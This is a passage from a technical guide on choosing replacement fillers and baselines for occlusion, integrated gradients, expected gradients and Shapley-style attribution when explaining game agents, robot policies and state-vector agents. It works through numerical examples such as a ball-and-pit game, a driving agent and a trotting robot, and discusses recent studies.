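When a patch is filled with the mean of each pixel across frames, a target that covers a pixel in 5% of frames leaves a 5% trace, which is barely visible. A robot arm present in half of the frames leaves a half-transparent arm, which the agent has never seen. Using the median instead removes the trace completely if the background is constant and visible in more than half of the frames.

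Randomised visuals remove most of this advantage. In the randomised set-ups, the colours and textures of everything except the target changed at every time step. Averaging many such frames gives roughly the middle of the colour range everywhere, so the filler is again a grey patch. Dai and colleagues avoided this by using the simulator's standard visuals both for the frames they averaged and for the frames they explained. The patch then matches its surroundings, but if the agent was trained on randomised visuals, the whole frame may be unlike its training frames, even without the patch.

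They also trained agents whose visuals changed only between episodes. For these agents, a mean over a single episode would keep the table's colour right. If the colours change at every step, the simulator can redraw the same frame without the object.

When the camera moves, a pixel no longer corresponds to a fixed place in the scene. Dai and colleagues moved the camera in only one test, by 20 cm. Using a mean frame from the old position after that move would paste in the wrong part of the scene. In a scrolling game, or with a camera on the robot's wrist, the mean frame is a smear that resembles neither the object nor what is behind it. One solution is to average only frames with a similar camera position, if there are enough of them.

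### Removing whole objects

*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* removes an object by filling its outline with the background colour. On a uniform background, this removes the object completely and adds no edges. Each object gets one score, so there is no patch size to choose, and the result is easy to describe.

Object removal needs a way to find objects, and it tests only the ones it finds. A list of the objects in Breakout would contain the ball, the paddle and the bricks, but not the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added. A sliding patch can reveal such a cue because it passes over the whole frame.

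The background colour is also wrong wherever objects overlap. If the ball is in front of the bricks, filling its outline with black leaves a hole that looks like a missing brick.

Removing an object cleanly can still produce a frame that represents a different game situation. In Breakout, the ball is missing until the player launches it, so an agent that sees no ball may respond as it learned to before a launch. The score then compares the current moment with the moment before a launch. This comparison is valid, but it does not show how the agent would act if it did not know where the ball was.

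### Learned inpainting

Inpainting uses a second network to fill the region with content that fits the surroundings. If that network was trained on frames from the same environment, it can continue a textured table or a maze wall that no single colour would match. Inpainting suits moving cameras and randomised visuals because it bases the filler on the current frame rather than on an average.

The inpainting network may also put back the object it was supposed to remove. If an enemy's shadow is still visible, the most likely filler is an enemy. The score is then close to zero because the altered frame is nearly the same as the original. Inpainting is a conditional replacement, so it measures the information a region adds to the rest of the frame. A region can add none even if the agent uses only that region.

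Several fillers may be plausible, so one sample is not enough. The filler can also contain faults too small for a person to notice that still affect the agent. Running the inpainting network on regions known to be empty is a useful check, because any change in the agent's output there comes from the filler.

### When two cues carry the same information

Hiding one of two redundant cues may not change the output, whatever replaces it. For agents, the second cue is often outside the frame. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, perturbed only the latest frame seen by a Pong agent with a recurrent memory. That memory may still hold the ball's position and direction, so a low score for the ball shows that the agent could do without the ball in this frame, but not that it ignores the ball.

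Agents without a memory often receive several frames at once. In a version of Pong built by Beylier and colleagues, the agent sees four consecutive frames, and the ball moves 4 pixels sideways and 2 pixels up or down per frame. If a Gaussian mask with a variance of 25 is centred on the ball in the newest frame and applied at the same place in all four, its weights at the ball's positions, from newest to oldest, are 1, 0.67, 0.20 and 0.03. The ball in the oldest frame is therefore almost unchanged. To hide the ball in every frame, the mask has to be centred on it in each one.

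Joint readings can also duplicate what the camera shows. When Dai and colleagues made the Jaco arm invisible, the agent trained with joint readings and randomised visuals still succeeded in 92% of test episodes, compared with 99% when the arm was visible. Either this agent doesn't use the image of the arm, or it does but can manage without it. Hiding the arm, replacing the joint readings, and doing both at once would distinguish these cases. Replacing the joint readings is enough to make the agent fail if only they matter, but if either source is sufficient, the agent fails only when both are missing.

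The compute needed to test every pair of regions grows quickly with the number of regions. A 16 by 16 grid needs 256 single tests but 32,640 pair tests. It is more practical to test only pairs that are likely to be redundant, such as an object and its shadow, or to hide many regions at random.

### Patch size and spacing

A patch smaller than an object leaves part of it visible. If the agent can recognise a paddle from any half of it, a patch that covers a third will score close to zero everywhere along the paddle. A very large patch hides several objects at once, so the map cannot show which of them mattered.

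Patch size also affects where the score appears. Every patch that touches a small object gets a score, so the object shows up on the map at about the size of the patch. For a ball of 2 by 2 pixels and the Gaussian mask with a variance of 25, the squared score is spread over an effective area of $25\pi$, about 79 pixels, if the logits change in proportion to the mask's weight at the ball. Only about 5% of the total falls on the ball.

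This makes the total saliency on each object hard to interpret. Beylier and colleagues calculated these totals for their version of Pong. The blur-based method put more than 60% of its saliency on the background, but so did two gradient-based methods, so the size of the mask can't be the only reason. All three methods also gave more weight to the agent's displayed score than layer-wise relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency from the paddle may spill over onto the score when the paddle is near the top wall.

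Spacing determines how many patches the practitioner needs. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result to the size of the frame. On their 80 by 80 frames, this takes 256 evaluations instead of 6,400. An object midway between four grid points is 3.5 pixels from the nearest one, and the mask centered on that point has a weight of 0.78 at the object. Under the same assumption of a proportional response, the object's squared score is about 61% of what it would be on a grid point. A difference of this size between the scores of two small objects may therefore come from the grid, which the practitioner can quickly check by moving the grid two pixels.

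Hard-edged circles leave some pixels uncovered if they are spaced too widely. Circles of radius $R$ on a square grid cover every pixel as long as the spacing is at most $\sqrt{2}R$, which is about 7 pixels for a radius of 5. With a spacing of 10, an object in a gap between the circles would never be hidden.

It helps to make one map with patches the size of the smallest object in the frame and another with patches the size of the largest. If a region scores only with the larger patch, it may contain a large object or two redundant cues. Blurring requires choosing both the width of the mask, which controls where detail disappears, and the width of the blur, which controls how much of it disappears.

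### Recent uses on game agents and robot policies

The blur from 2018 is still in use. Beylier and colleagues (2025) applied it with the same mask variance to Atari agents and to their version of Pong. Their comparison with other saliency methods varies more than the filler, so it does not isolate the filler's effect.

Researchers now also perturb the images given to vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied one such policy, π0.5, in *Embodied Interpretability*. They define the perturbation as replacing part of the input with its average over the training data, but their algorithm uses a blurred copy of the frame. It draws random masks that each blur many regions at once, then scores each region by the average squared change in the action over the masks that blurred it.

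Random masks help detect redundant cues. Suppose each mask hides each region independently with probability 0.3, and the action changes by 1 only if two particular cues are both hidden. Hiding the cues one at a time gives both a score of 0. If a region's score is instead the average change over the random masks that hide it, each cue scores 0.3, because the other cue is also hidden in 30% of those masks. An irrelevant region still scores 0.09, because 9% of the masks that hide it also hide both cues. If a single cue determines the action, that cue scores 1 and every irrelevant region scores 0.3. A background region's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score an irrelevant region would get.

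Zhang and colleagues varied the number of masks and the mask ratio but kept the same blur. They chose 100 masks and a ratio of 0.3 because these changed the actions least. This criterion favours gentle perturbations, but it is not evidence that the map is more accurate. Anyone repeating the work should check what the ratio means, because the algorithm defines the same symbol as the probability of keeping a region.

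The study aimed to find out whether the policy relies on irrelevant parts of the scene, including the colour of the background walls. Blurring cannot test for reliance on wall colour, because a blurred wall keeps its colour. The share of high-scoring regions that were irrelevant correlated with task success (−0.77 at the best of five cut-offs), so the maps contain useful information. But a low share does not rule out reliance on the colour of a large surface.

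In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied the filler, using background replacement, black or a mosaic to cover the target object, the gripper, the whole robot or the background. They measured how often the robot completed its task, which tests the effect on whole episodes rather than on a single action. With background replacement, hiding the target lowered the average success rate of the robot policy π0.5 by 76 percentage points. The success rate of OpenVLA, another robot policy, fell by 48 points when the target was hidden and by 69 when the whole robot was hidden.

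Shi and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA depends more on seeing the robot than on seeing the target. But the policy may break down because it has never seen a scene without a robot. Dai and colleagues say they cannot rule out this explanation for their results with invisible arms. Changing the filler does not settle the question, because a black robot shape and a mosaic are just as unfamiliar. Hiding only some of the robot's parts would help. For π0.5, hiding all of the robot except the gripper did much less harm than hiding the whole robot, so an incomplete robot is not enough to make that policy fail.

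The choice of filler matters more when the scores become training data. *ActGaze* (2026) uses scores from visual interventions to teach a robot policy where to look. If a filler resembles the target, as the blurred spot did for some of the reaching agents, this kind of training could teach the policy to look in the wrong places.

### Picking two fillers

A comparison between two fillers is most informative if they fail in different ways. Blur and the mean frame both leave an empty, single-coloured table unchanged, so their agreement there means little. The following pairs are reasonable starting points:

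| Scene | First filler | Second filler |
|---|---|---|
| Game with a uniform background | Object filled with the background colour | Local blur, which leaves a trace of the object |
| Fixed camera and steady colours | Patch from the mean or median frame | Local blur, which does not depend on other frames |
| Colours that change between episodes | Patch from the mean frame of the same episode | Inpainting |
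| Moving camera | Local blur | Inpainting |
| Large area whose colour may be the cue | Another colour the area has during play | Noise, averaged over many draws |

If a region scores high with one filler and low with the other, the altered frames are worth checking first. Often one filler has left the object visible or created something that looks like a new object.

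## Choosing a baseline image for integrated gradients on frames

Integrated gradients needs a complete second image as its baseline, whereas a patch or local blur changes only one part of the frame at a time. The choice of baseline matters even for the simplest network, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives a score of zero to any pixel that has the same value in both images, however much that pixel affects the decision.

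### A ball, a hazard and three colours

Suppose a platform game shows a bright ball in a dark sky and a dark pit in a bright floor. The agent's logit for jumping is $2a - 3b$, where $a$ is the brightness of the ball's pixel and $b$ is the brightness of the pit's pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the current frame $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the logit is 2. Without the ball ($a = 0$) it would be 2 lower, and without the pit ($b = 1$) it would be 3 lower, so the pit is the stronger reason to jump.

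With a baseline of $(a', b')$, integrated gradients gives the ball $2(1 - a')$ and the pit $3b'$:

| Baseline | Ball | Pit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| White (1) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. The function is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and neither saturation nor off-distribution inputs affect the scores. The black baseline makes the pit look irrelevant, and the white baseline makes the ball look irrelevant. The two objects' ranking flips at a baseline brightness of 0.4. No single-colour baseline can give scores of 2 and 3, which match the effects of removing each object, because the baseline would have to be dark at the ball and bright at the pit.

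Integrated gradients also misses the parts of a photograph that match the baseline's colour. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied it to Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the animal. With a baseline of another colour, the map left out the parts of the image in that colour instead.

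A simple precaution is to draw $|x - x'|$ as a second image next to the saliency map. A low score is uninformative wherever that image is close to zero.

### Constant colours and noise

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, points out that an "uninformative" baseline can be uninformative to a person, with respect to the data, or to the model. Black, white and noise images are uninformative to a person but may still be informative to an agent, depending on what it learned to detect on the screen.

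In CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game, black can carry information. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) trained an agent on a version that paints two small squares in the top left corner of each frame to show the agent's speed. A black left square means full speed to the left, and a black right square means full speed downwards. An all-black baseline therefore shows an agent moving left and falling at full speed. If the agent is falling at full speed in the actual frame, the right square matches the baseline and gets a score of zero, even if the falling speed determines where the agent lands. A white baseline has the same problem with full speed to the right and upwards.

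The meaning of zero also depends on the input format. Some agents receive the difference between two successive frames, where zero means that nothing moved. An all-zero input is then an ordinary observation and a reasonable baseline for questions about movement.

A noise baseline has no single colour, so it does not exclude any one colour from the attribution map. Sundararajan and colleagues consider noise as free of signal as a black image, although they expect black to give cleaner maps of edges. With a noise baseline, "missing" means that a pixel could have any value, regardless of its neighbours. In a single draw of uniform noise, the baseline falls within 0.05 of the real value at about 10% of mid-grey pixels. These pixels get almost no score, which leaves random gaps in the map. Averaging the scores over many draws fills in the gaps.

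Sturmfels and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise centred on the image. This is a weak choice for a nearly linear network. The noise raises a pixel as often as it lowers it, so the differences $x_i - x'_i$ average to zero unless the pixel is near the limit of the valid range.

Another of their options is the maximum-distance baseline, which sets every pixel to the valid value furthest from its real one. No pixel then equals its baseline, and the ball and the pit get attributions of 2 and 3. But the baseline is a high-contrast negative of the frame that still shows the objects' outlines, so it represents the opposite of each pixel rather than missing information. Few agents have seen an inverted screen.

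### A blurred copy of the frame

If the baseline is a blurred copy of the frame, only fine detail counts as missing. Large shapes and average colours stay, so the scores measure what the detail contributes. Sturmfels and colleagues warn that a blurred baseline favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.

The contrast figures for local blurs also apply here, because the contrast that the blur removes is the difference $x_i - x'_i$. With a blur of width 3, a ball of 2 by 2 pixels loses 93% of its contrast at the centre and gets a score of about 1.9 in the example. A pit of 18 by 18 pixels loses 1% and gets 0.03 at its centre. A wider blur would raise the pit's score but also move the baseline closer to a single colour. Sturmfels and colleagues used a width of 20 pixels on photographs, which would flatten most of a game frame only 64 or 84 pixels wide.

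### The mean frame

If the baseline is the mean frame, a "missing" pixel is one that has the usual value for its position on the screen. The mean frame is computed from the agent's own episodes, so it is uninformative with respect to that data.

The trace that an object leaves in the mean frame also lowers the object's own score. If an object of brightness $o$ covers a pixel in a fraction $p$ of frames, and the background there has brightness $g$, the pixel differs from the mean frame by $(1-p)(o-g)$ when the object is present. The score therefore loses a fraction $p$ of the contrast $o-g$. A ball that covers a given pixel in 2% of frames keeps 98% of the contrast, and a paddle that covers a pixel in 60% of frames keeps 40%. Static objects, such as the walls of a maze, the base of a robot or a goal in a fixed place, keep none, so they never appear on the map even if the agent depends on them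 at every step.

When the object is absent, the difference from the mean frame is $-p(o-g)$, so an empty spot can also get a score. For example, a spot where the paddle usually stands can get a score when the paddle is not there. With a black baseline and a black background, the empty spot equals the baseline, so its score is zero.

Dai and colleagues compared black and mean-frame baselines on the same reaching robots for which they replaced the blurred spot with a mean-frame patch. Judging example maps by eye, they found that the black baseline produced additional artefacts and the mean frame gave better results. They did not report a metric.

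Their result should be read with caution because of the formula. Under a fixed camera, the table and the robot's base look much the same in every frame, so the mean frame gives them scores near zero and the map looks cleaner, even if the agent relies on the edge of the table to judge distance. The comparison supports using the mean frame to show how a moving target and a moving arm contribute, but it can't show that the fixed parts of the scene are irrelevant. Dai and colleagues preferred occlusion to both versions of integrated gradients for the rest of their analysis, again because its maps looked the most interpretable.

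### Averaging over many real frames

A mean frame blends many frames into an image that the agent never saw. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, uses the frames one at a time and averages the scores instead:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

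Here $D$ is a collection of real observations, and $U(0,1)$ means that every fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each step draws one frame and one fraction, mixes the frame with the observation in that proportion, and takes the gradient at the mixture. The gradient is then multiplied by the difference between the observation and the drawn frame, and the score is the average of these products over all steps. "Missing" now means that the agent could be looking at any frame from the collection.

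The expected gradients scores sum to the output at the observation minus the average output over the collection. For a value function, that average is the agent's mean value during play, which is the right neutral level. The network's output on a mean frame may not match it. Suppose the current frame has a value of 11 and the average is 10. Expected gradients distributes 1 among the pixels, but integrated gradients would distribute 16 if the network gave the mean frame, which is unlike its training frames, a value of −5.

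The choice of baseline frames determines what the scores explain. With frames from all of play, they explain why this moment differs from a typical one, while frames in which the agent waited are better for explaining why it jumps now. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) mentions a precedent from particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. In a game, the equivalent would be averaging over frames without an enemy.

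Averaging over baselines, which Sturmfels and colleagues present as a way to avoid missing the baseline's colour, solves only part of that problem. In the example, averaging the scores for a black and a white baseline gives 1 for the ball and 1.5 for the pit, the same as a mid-grey baseline. For any linear function, averaging the scores over baselines gives the same result as using the average baseline, so a pixel equal to that average still gets zero. Real networks are not linear, so the two results can differ, but an object that looks the same in every sampled frame gets zero from any network. If the sample includes frames from other levels or layouts, such objects can get nonzero scores.

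Expected gradients needs more gradient evaluations than a single baseline does, because its estimate varies with both the sampled baseline frame and the interpolation fraction. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples and found that the total attribution converged to the correct sum more slowly than with one baseline. Neighbouring frames of an episode are nearly identical, so 500 frames from many episodes are much more informative than 500 in a row. If the agent receives four frames at once, the samples should be whole stacks, because mixing frames from different moments would show impossible movements. If the agent has a recurrent memory, the user must also choose what that memory contains, and keeping its real contents limits the explanation to what the latest frame adds.

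Although every baseline is now a real frame, the intermediate images along the path still blend two scenes, and the agent may respond to them in unexpected ways.

### A frame rendered without the object

A simulator can often render the current scene again without one object. "Missing" then means that the object is not in the scene, and the background, lighting and shadows are all correct. In the example, removing both objects gives a baseline that is dark where the ball was and bright where the pit was, so the scores are 2 and 3.

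Pixels that are the same in the renderings with and without the object get a score of zero, so all the attribution goes to the object, its shadow and its reflections. The scores sum to $F(x)$ minus the output without the object, which is the occlusion score with a perfect filler. Integrated gradients also shows how the scores are divided within the object, for example between an enemy's head and body. If only the total matters, two forward passes are enough to compute it.

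With this baseline, integrated gradients can't identify a cue that nobody thought to remove. If the practitioner removes only the ball, the pit scores zero because it is still in the baseline. To compare several objects, the practitioner can remove them all at once or make a separate rendering for each. The two methods can give different scores when the objects interact, as the enemy and the ammunition did. A frame from a real robot's camera can't be re-rendered, but a second photograph taken after removing the object is a close substitute if nothing else moves.

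### Maximum-entropy baselines

Tan's own proposal is a baseline that is uninformative to the model. For a classifier, it is the input at which the predicted probabilities are as evenly spread as possible. Entropy measures this spread, and the same definition works for a policy with $n$ discrete actions:

$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\; H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid z)\big), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid z)\log \pi(a \mid z)$$

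where $z$ ranges over possible input images and $a$ over actions. The entropy is greatest when every action has a probability of $1/n$, the neutral point for a policy. Gradient ascent on the pixels finds such an image, and the practitioner can reuse it for every observation. "Missing" means that the agent has no preference among its actions.

However, more than one image can produce an even spread of probabilities. If the agent in the example has a second action, waiting, with a logit fixed at 0, the two actions are equally likely whenever $2a = 3b$. The black image $(0, 0)$ and the image $(1, \tfrac{2}{3})$ both meet this condition. With the black image as the baseline, the ball's attribution is 2 and the pit's is 0. With the other image, the ball's is 0 and the pit's is 2. Both images have the maximum entropy and give the same total attribution, but they assign it to different objects.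 Gradient ascent can find either one depending on where it starts, so it is worth repeating the search from several starting images.

A policy can also be indifferent because strong reasons for different actions cancel out. An agent with an obstacle straight ahead may be equally inclined to go left and right, even though the frame is full of information it uses. Inspecting the image that the search returns is therefore safer than relying on the policy's entropy alone. Another option is to use one of the agent's real frames where the policy is nearly uniform because nothing is happening.

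A value function outputs one number, not a set of probabilities, so it has no entropy to maximise. The policy's maximum-entropy image is not necessarily a neutral baseline for the value function, since an agent can be indifferent between its actions in a very good situation or a very bad one. Maximising entropy also fails for many continuous policies, which output the mean of a normal distribution whose width is the same for every observation. The entropy depends only on the width, so every frame has the same entropy and the method cannot pick one as the baseline.

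Martino and Tschiatschek avoid choosing a baseline image in advance. Their method, FRInGe, starts at the real input and changes it in small steps so that the predicted probabilities move towards an even spread, adding up the gradients along the way. The scores sum to the output at the real input minus the output at the last image reached, but whether that image has even probabilities needs a separate check. The target can also be a tie between two chosen classes. For an agent, these could be the action it took and the runner-up, which suits the question of why it preferred one to the other. They tested the method on six ImageNet classifiers, not on agents. It did clearly better on one quality measure and was competitive on the others. It needs a set of probabilities, so it doesn't extend to a scalar value.

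### A baseline inside the network

Integrated gradients can start from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Hilton and colleagues did this for their CoinRun agent, using the third of its five convolutional layers, where they had found units that respond to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Write the value function as $V(x) = G(h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the layer's activations and $G$ is the rest of the network. Their baseline was the zero activation vector, and the scores for a frame were

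$$h(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla G\big(\alpha\, h(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

They approximated the integral with ten steps. The scores sum to $V(x) - G(0)$.

Zero has a clearer meaning here than on the screen. The layer uses ReLU, so a zero activation means the unit does not detect its pattern. Hilton and colleagues chose zero because it tends to be a good baseline in practice and because $G(0)$ was of the same order as the average value. They could therefore read positive scores as good news and negative ones as bad news about collecting the coin. Two values of the same order can still differ considerably, so it helps to report both $G(0)$ and the average value.

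The factor in front of the integral has the same effect as before. When a unit detects nothing, its activation equals the baseline and it gets a score of zero, so this map can show that a buzzsaw lowers the value but not that the absence of buzzsaws raises it. However, some units may detect empty space, which would then get a score. The all-zero vector may be off-distribution, since real frames may never switch off every unit at once. The scores refer to units and coarse positions, so connecting them to objects on the screen takes a further step. Hilton and colleagues did this by finding the patches of real frames to which the units responded most strongly.

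### The choices side by side

The table gives the scores for the ball and the pit under each baseline. The row for the mean frame assumes a fixed camera, a ball that covers its pixel in 10% of frames, and a pit that is always there. Expected gradients with the same frames would give the same scores, because the example is linear.

| Baseline | What "missing" means | Ball | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|
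| Black | No light | 2 | 0 |
| White | Full brightness | 0 | 3 |
| Uniform noise, averaged | Any brightness | 1 | 1.5 |
| Maximum distance | The opposite brightness | 2 | 3 |
| Blurred copy (small ball, large pit) | No fine detail | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Mean frame | The usual appearance of the position | 1.8 | 0 |
| Many real frames, averaged | Any moment of play | 1.8 | 0 |
| Scene rendered without both objects | Neither object is there | 2 | 3 |
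| Maximum entropy | No preference between jumping and waiting | 0 to 2 | 2 minus the ball's score |

The last row covers the baselines with brightness values between 0 and 1.

### Comparisons on image classifiers

Quantitative comparisons of these baselines come mostly from image classifiers. In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues computed maps for 1,000 correctly classified photographs with each baseline, then replaced the highest-scored pixels with either a mean value or blurred pixels and recorded how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test used blurring, which suggests that a baseline can do better when it matches the test. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines were only slightly better than random. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a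 best baseline.

They also showed why judging maps by eye is risky. They used a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner is proportional to the digit, much like the hint pixels in the Atari experiments. A simple edge detector traced the digit, as a person would expect a good map to do. Expected gradients marked the corner, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it. The corner is black for a zero, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would have given it a score of zero on those images.

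Tan's comparison shows that the ranking of baselines can depend on the network. On a small fully connected network for MNIST, the average score (higher is better) was 0.274 with a blurred baseline and 0.210 with uniform noise. On ResNet18, a larger convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, noise scored 0.447 and blur 0.379. The maximum-entropy baseline scored highest on the small network, at 0.321, but slightly below both kinds of noise on ResNet18. The test filled in removed pixels with values from the maximum-entropy image, so it may have favoured that baseline.

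The most recent figures come from *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 classifier. Its metric, DiffID, is an insertion score minus a deletion score. The insertion score is the classifier's average confidence as pixels are restored, starting with the highest-scored, and the deletion score is its average confidence as pixels are removed in the same order. A good attribution map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. In the main test with a black baseline, standard integrated gradients scored 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, for a DiffID of 0.159. Taking the difference is meant to cancel biases that come from altering the images. If both tests use the same filler for missing pixels, a random order of pixels should have a DiffID around zero.

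Kim and colleagues tried three baselines with standard integrated gradients and with two variants that replace its straight-line path with a different one. Guided integrated gradients first moves the pixels with the smallest gradients, and spectral integrated gradients adds coarse structure before fine detail.

| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
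| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline from a zero (black) image to blur nearly doubled the standard method's score. Each method had a different best baseline. The spectral method led the standard one by 0.189 when both used the zero image, but by only 0.042 when each used its best baseline. Much of the newer method's apparent advantage therefore comes from using the standard method with a black image.

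The baseline can matter as much as the method on agent frames too, so a comparison of methods on an agent should try several baselines for each. But these results on photographs don't establish which baseline is best for an agent. Photographs have no fixed layout, and the "mean" in this test is an average colour for each channel, whereas an agent's mean frame contains the walls and the floor. Game frames also have large uniform areas, where blurring changes little.

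### Selecting baselines for an agent

For a question about a particular object, the most direct baseline is the frame rendered without it, if the simulator allows that. For a map of the whole frame, expected gradients over the agent's own frames is a good default, especially when explaining the value function. Unlike the mean frame, it also works with a moving camera. With a fixed camera, the mean frame is a substitute that takes less compute, if the network's output on it is close to the average output during play.

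Both of these miss static objects, so they need a second baseline that does not come from the same frames. Running integrated gradients once with black and once with white covers every pixel, because each pixel's brightness differs from at least one of them by 0.5 or more. The two maps should stay separate, since averaging them would bring back the problem with mid-grey pixels. If a wall scores zero against the mean frame but high against white, the practitioner can check it directly by rendering the scene with the wall moved or removed.

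## Choosing replacement values for state variables

No single number suits every variable in a state vector, whereas a single colour can fill a whole image. The variables have different units and ranges, so zero may be ordinary for one and impossible for another. A practitioner can choose one complete vector as the baseline, as integrated gradients requires, or draw replacement values from states the agent has visited, as Shapley methods usually do.

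### One state and three baselines

Suppose a driving agent observes its speed $v$ and the gap $g$ to the car ahead, and estimates the value of a state as $F(v,g) = vg$. Driving fast with plenty of room is therefore best. The current speed is 2 and the gap is 3, which gives a value of 6. Along the straight line from a baseline $(v', g')$, the gradient for speed equals the gap, whose average is halfway between $g'$ and $g$. The same holds for the gap with the roles reversed, so the scores are

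$$\mathrm{IG}_v = (v - v')\,\frac{g + g'}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_g = (g - g')\,\frac{v + v'}{2}$$

| Baseline (speed, gap) | What it represents | Value at the baseline | Speed's score | Gap's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Standing still, touching the car ahead | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | The agent's average speed and gap | 4 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| (2, 0) | The current speed with no gap | 0 | 0 | 6 |

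The gap's score ranges from −1.5 to 6 for the same agent in the same state, depending on the baseline. Compared with the average, the agent is driving faster, which raises the value, and following more closely, which lowers it. If the baseline has the same speed but no gap, the gap accounts for the entire value. The value is zero at both (0, 0) and (2, 0), so requiring a near-zero output would not determine which of these baselines to use.

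A "zero baseline" can mean either of the first two rows. Many training pipelines subtract each variable's training mean and divide by its standard deviation before the network receives it, so an all-zero input represents the average state. This rescaling does not itself change the scores, because the gradient grows by the same factor as the distance shrinks. But setting the network's input to zero gives scores of (3, 3) if the network takes raw values and (3.5, −1.5) if it takes normalised ones. It helps to report the baseline in physical units and to use the normalisation statistics saved with the agent.

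The mean is a good baseline for asking why a state differs from a typical one, but it may not be a possible state. If an agent drives laps of a circular track, its average position is the centre of the circle, where it has never been. Using the logged state closest to the mean avoids this problem, although several logged states may be equally close.

For a robot, a resting posture is often a better baseline. A standing robot's joint angles, contacts and orientation are physically consistent, and the scores explain why its current commands differ from those it gives at rest. The resting commands are rarely zero. If the actions are target joint angles, the robot has to keep commanding the standing angles to stay up. An upright robot's tilt reading matches this baseline and so scores zero, even if the robot would fall without that reading. An agent trained only to run may never have stood still,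 which would make the resting posture off-distribution.

A matched real state is a good baseline for explaining a single decision. The practitioner searches the log for a state similar to the current one in which the agent chose a different action, so the scores concentrate on the few variables that differ. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation before measuring similarity keeps the choice of units from affecting the match. Several matches are better than one because each may reveal a different reason for the decision. The states on the path between the current state and its match can still be impossible, unless the path follows a recorded trajectory.

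### Angles, contacts and unit vectors

Averaging can fail even for a single quantity. The arithmetic mean of the headings 350° and 10° is 180°, the opposite of the direction the agent was travelling. Encoding each heading as a cosine and a sine fixes this case, since the averages are 0.98 and 0, which correspond to a heading of 0°. But for headings of 90° and 270°, both averages are zero, and no angle has a cosine and sine that are both zero.

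To find a mean heading, the practitioner can average the cosines and sines of the headings and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. If the vector's length before rescaling is close to zero, the headings have no meaningful average, and headings from the log are a better replacement. Joint angles with a limited range do not wrap around, so the ordinary mean for each joint is an angle it can reach. Together, though, the mean angles may form a posture the robot never takes.

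Binary contacts have a similar problem. In an idealised trot, the front left and rear right feet touch the ground together, then the other two. Each foot is down half the time, so the mean contact is 0.5 for all four feet, which a binary sensor never outputs. Rounding gives either all 0s, as in a jump, or all 1s, as in standing, and neither occurs in the trot. Drawing each foot's contact independently makes all 16 patterns equally likely, but only 2 of them occur in the trot, so seven out of eight draws give a pattern that doesn't. Copying all four contacts from the same logged moment preserves the pattern.

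Robots often receive their orientation as a unit vector that gives the direction of gravity relative to the body, so the zero vector does not represent any orientation. The vector is (0, 0, −1) when the robot is upright and (0, 1, 0) when it lies on one side. The average of these two is (0, 0.5, −0.5), which has a length of only 0.71, so it isn't a valid orientation either. Rescaling it to length 1 gives a robot tilted by 45°, which is possible but perhaps only occurs while the robot is falling.

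Variables that together encode one quantity, such as a heading, a contact pattern or an orientation, should be replaced together. This includes the entries of a category encoded as a list with a single 1, such as the tool a robot is holding. Integrated gradients still gives each variable a score, and the sum of those scores is the score for the whole quantity.

### Drawing replacements from the agent's own states

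Instead of using a fixed baseline, the practitioner can hide some variables, fill them in repeatedly with values from the log, and average the outputs. Marginal replacement draws these values from any logged state, while conditional replacement draws them only from states in which the visible variables have their current values.

Suppose the driving agent's log contains only two states, which occur equally often. One is the current state, (2, 3), and the other is (0, 5), in which the agent waits at a distance. Their mean is (1, 4), the average state from before. The table gives the average value for each set of visible variables.

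| Visible variables | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Speed only | 8 | 6 |
| Gap only | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

With two variables, the Shapley value of speed is the average effect of revealing speed with the gap hidden and with the gap visible. Marginal replacement gives speed ½[(8 − 3) + (6 − 3)] = 4 and the gap ½[(3 − 3) + (6 − 8)] = −1. Conditional replacement gives each variable ½[(6 − 3) + (6 − 6)] = 1.5.

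The marginal result depends partly on the state (2, 5), in which the agent drives fast with a large gap. The agent never met this state, so the network's value of 10 for it is untested. Conditional replacement uses only states from the log. But here either variable alone identifies the state, so the two get equal scores however the network combines them.

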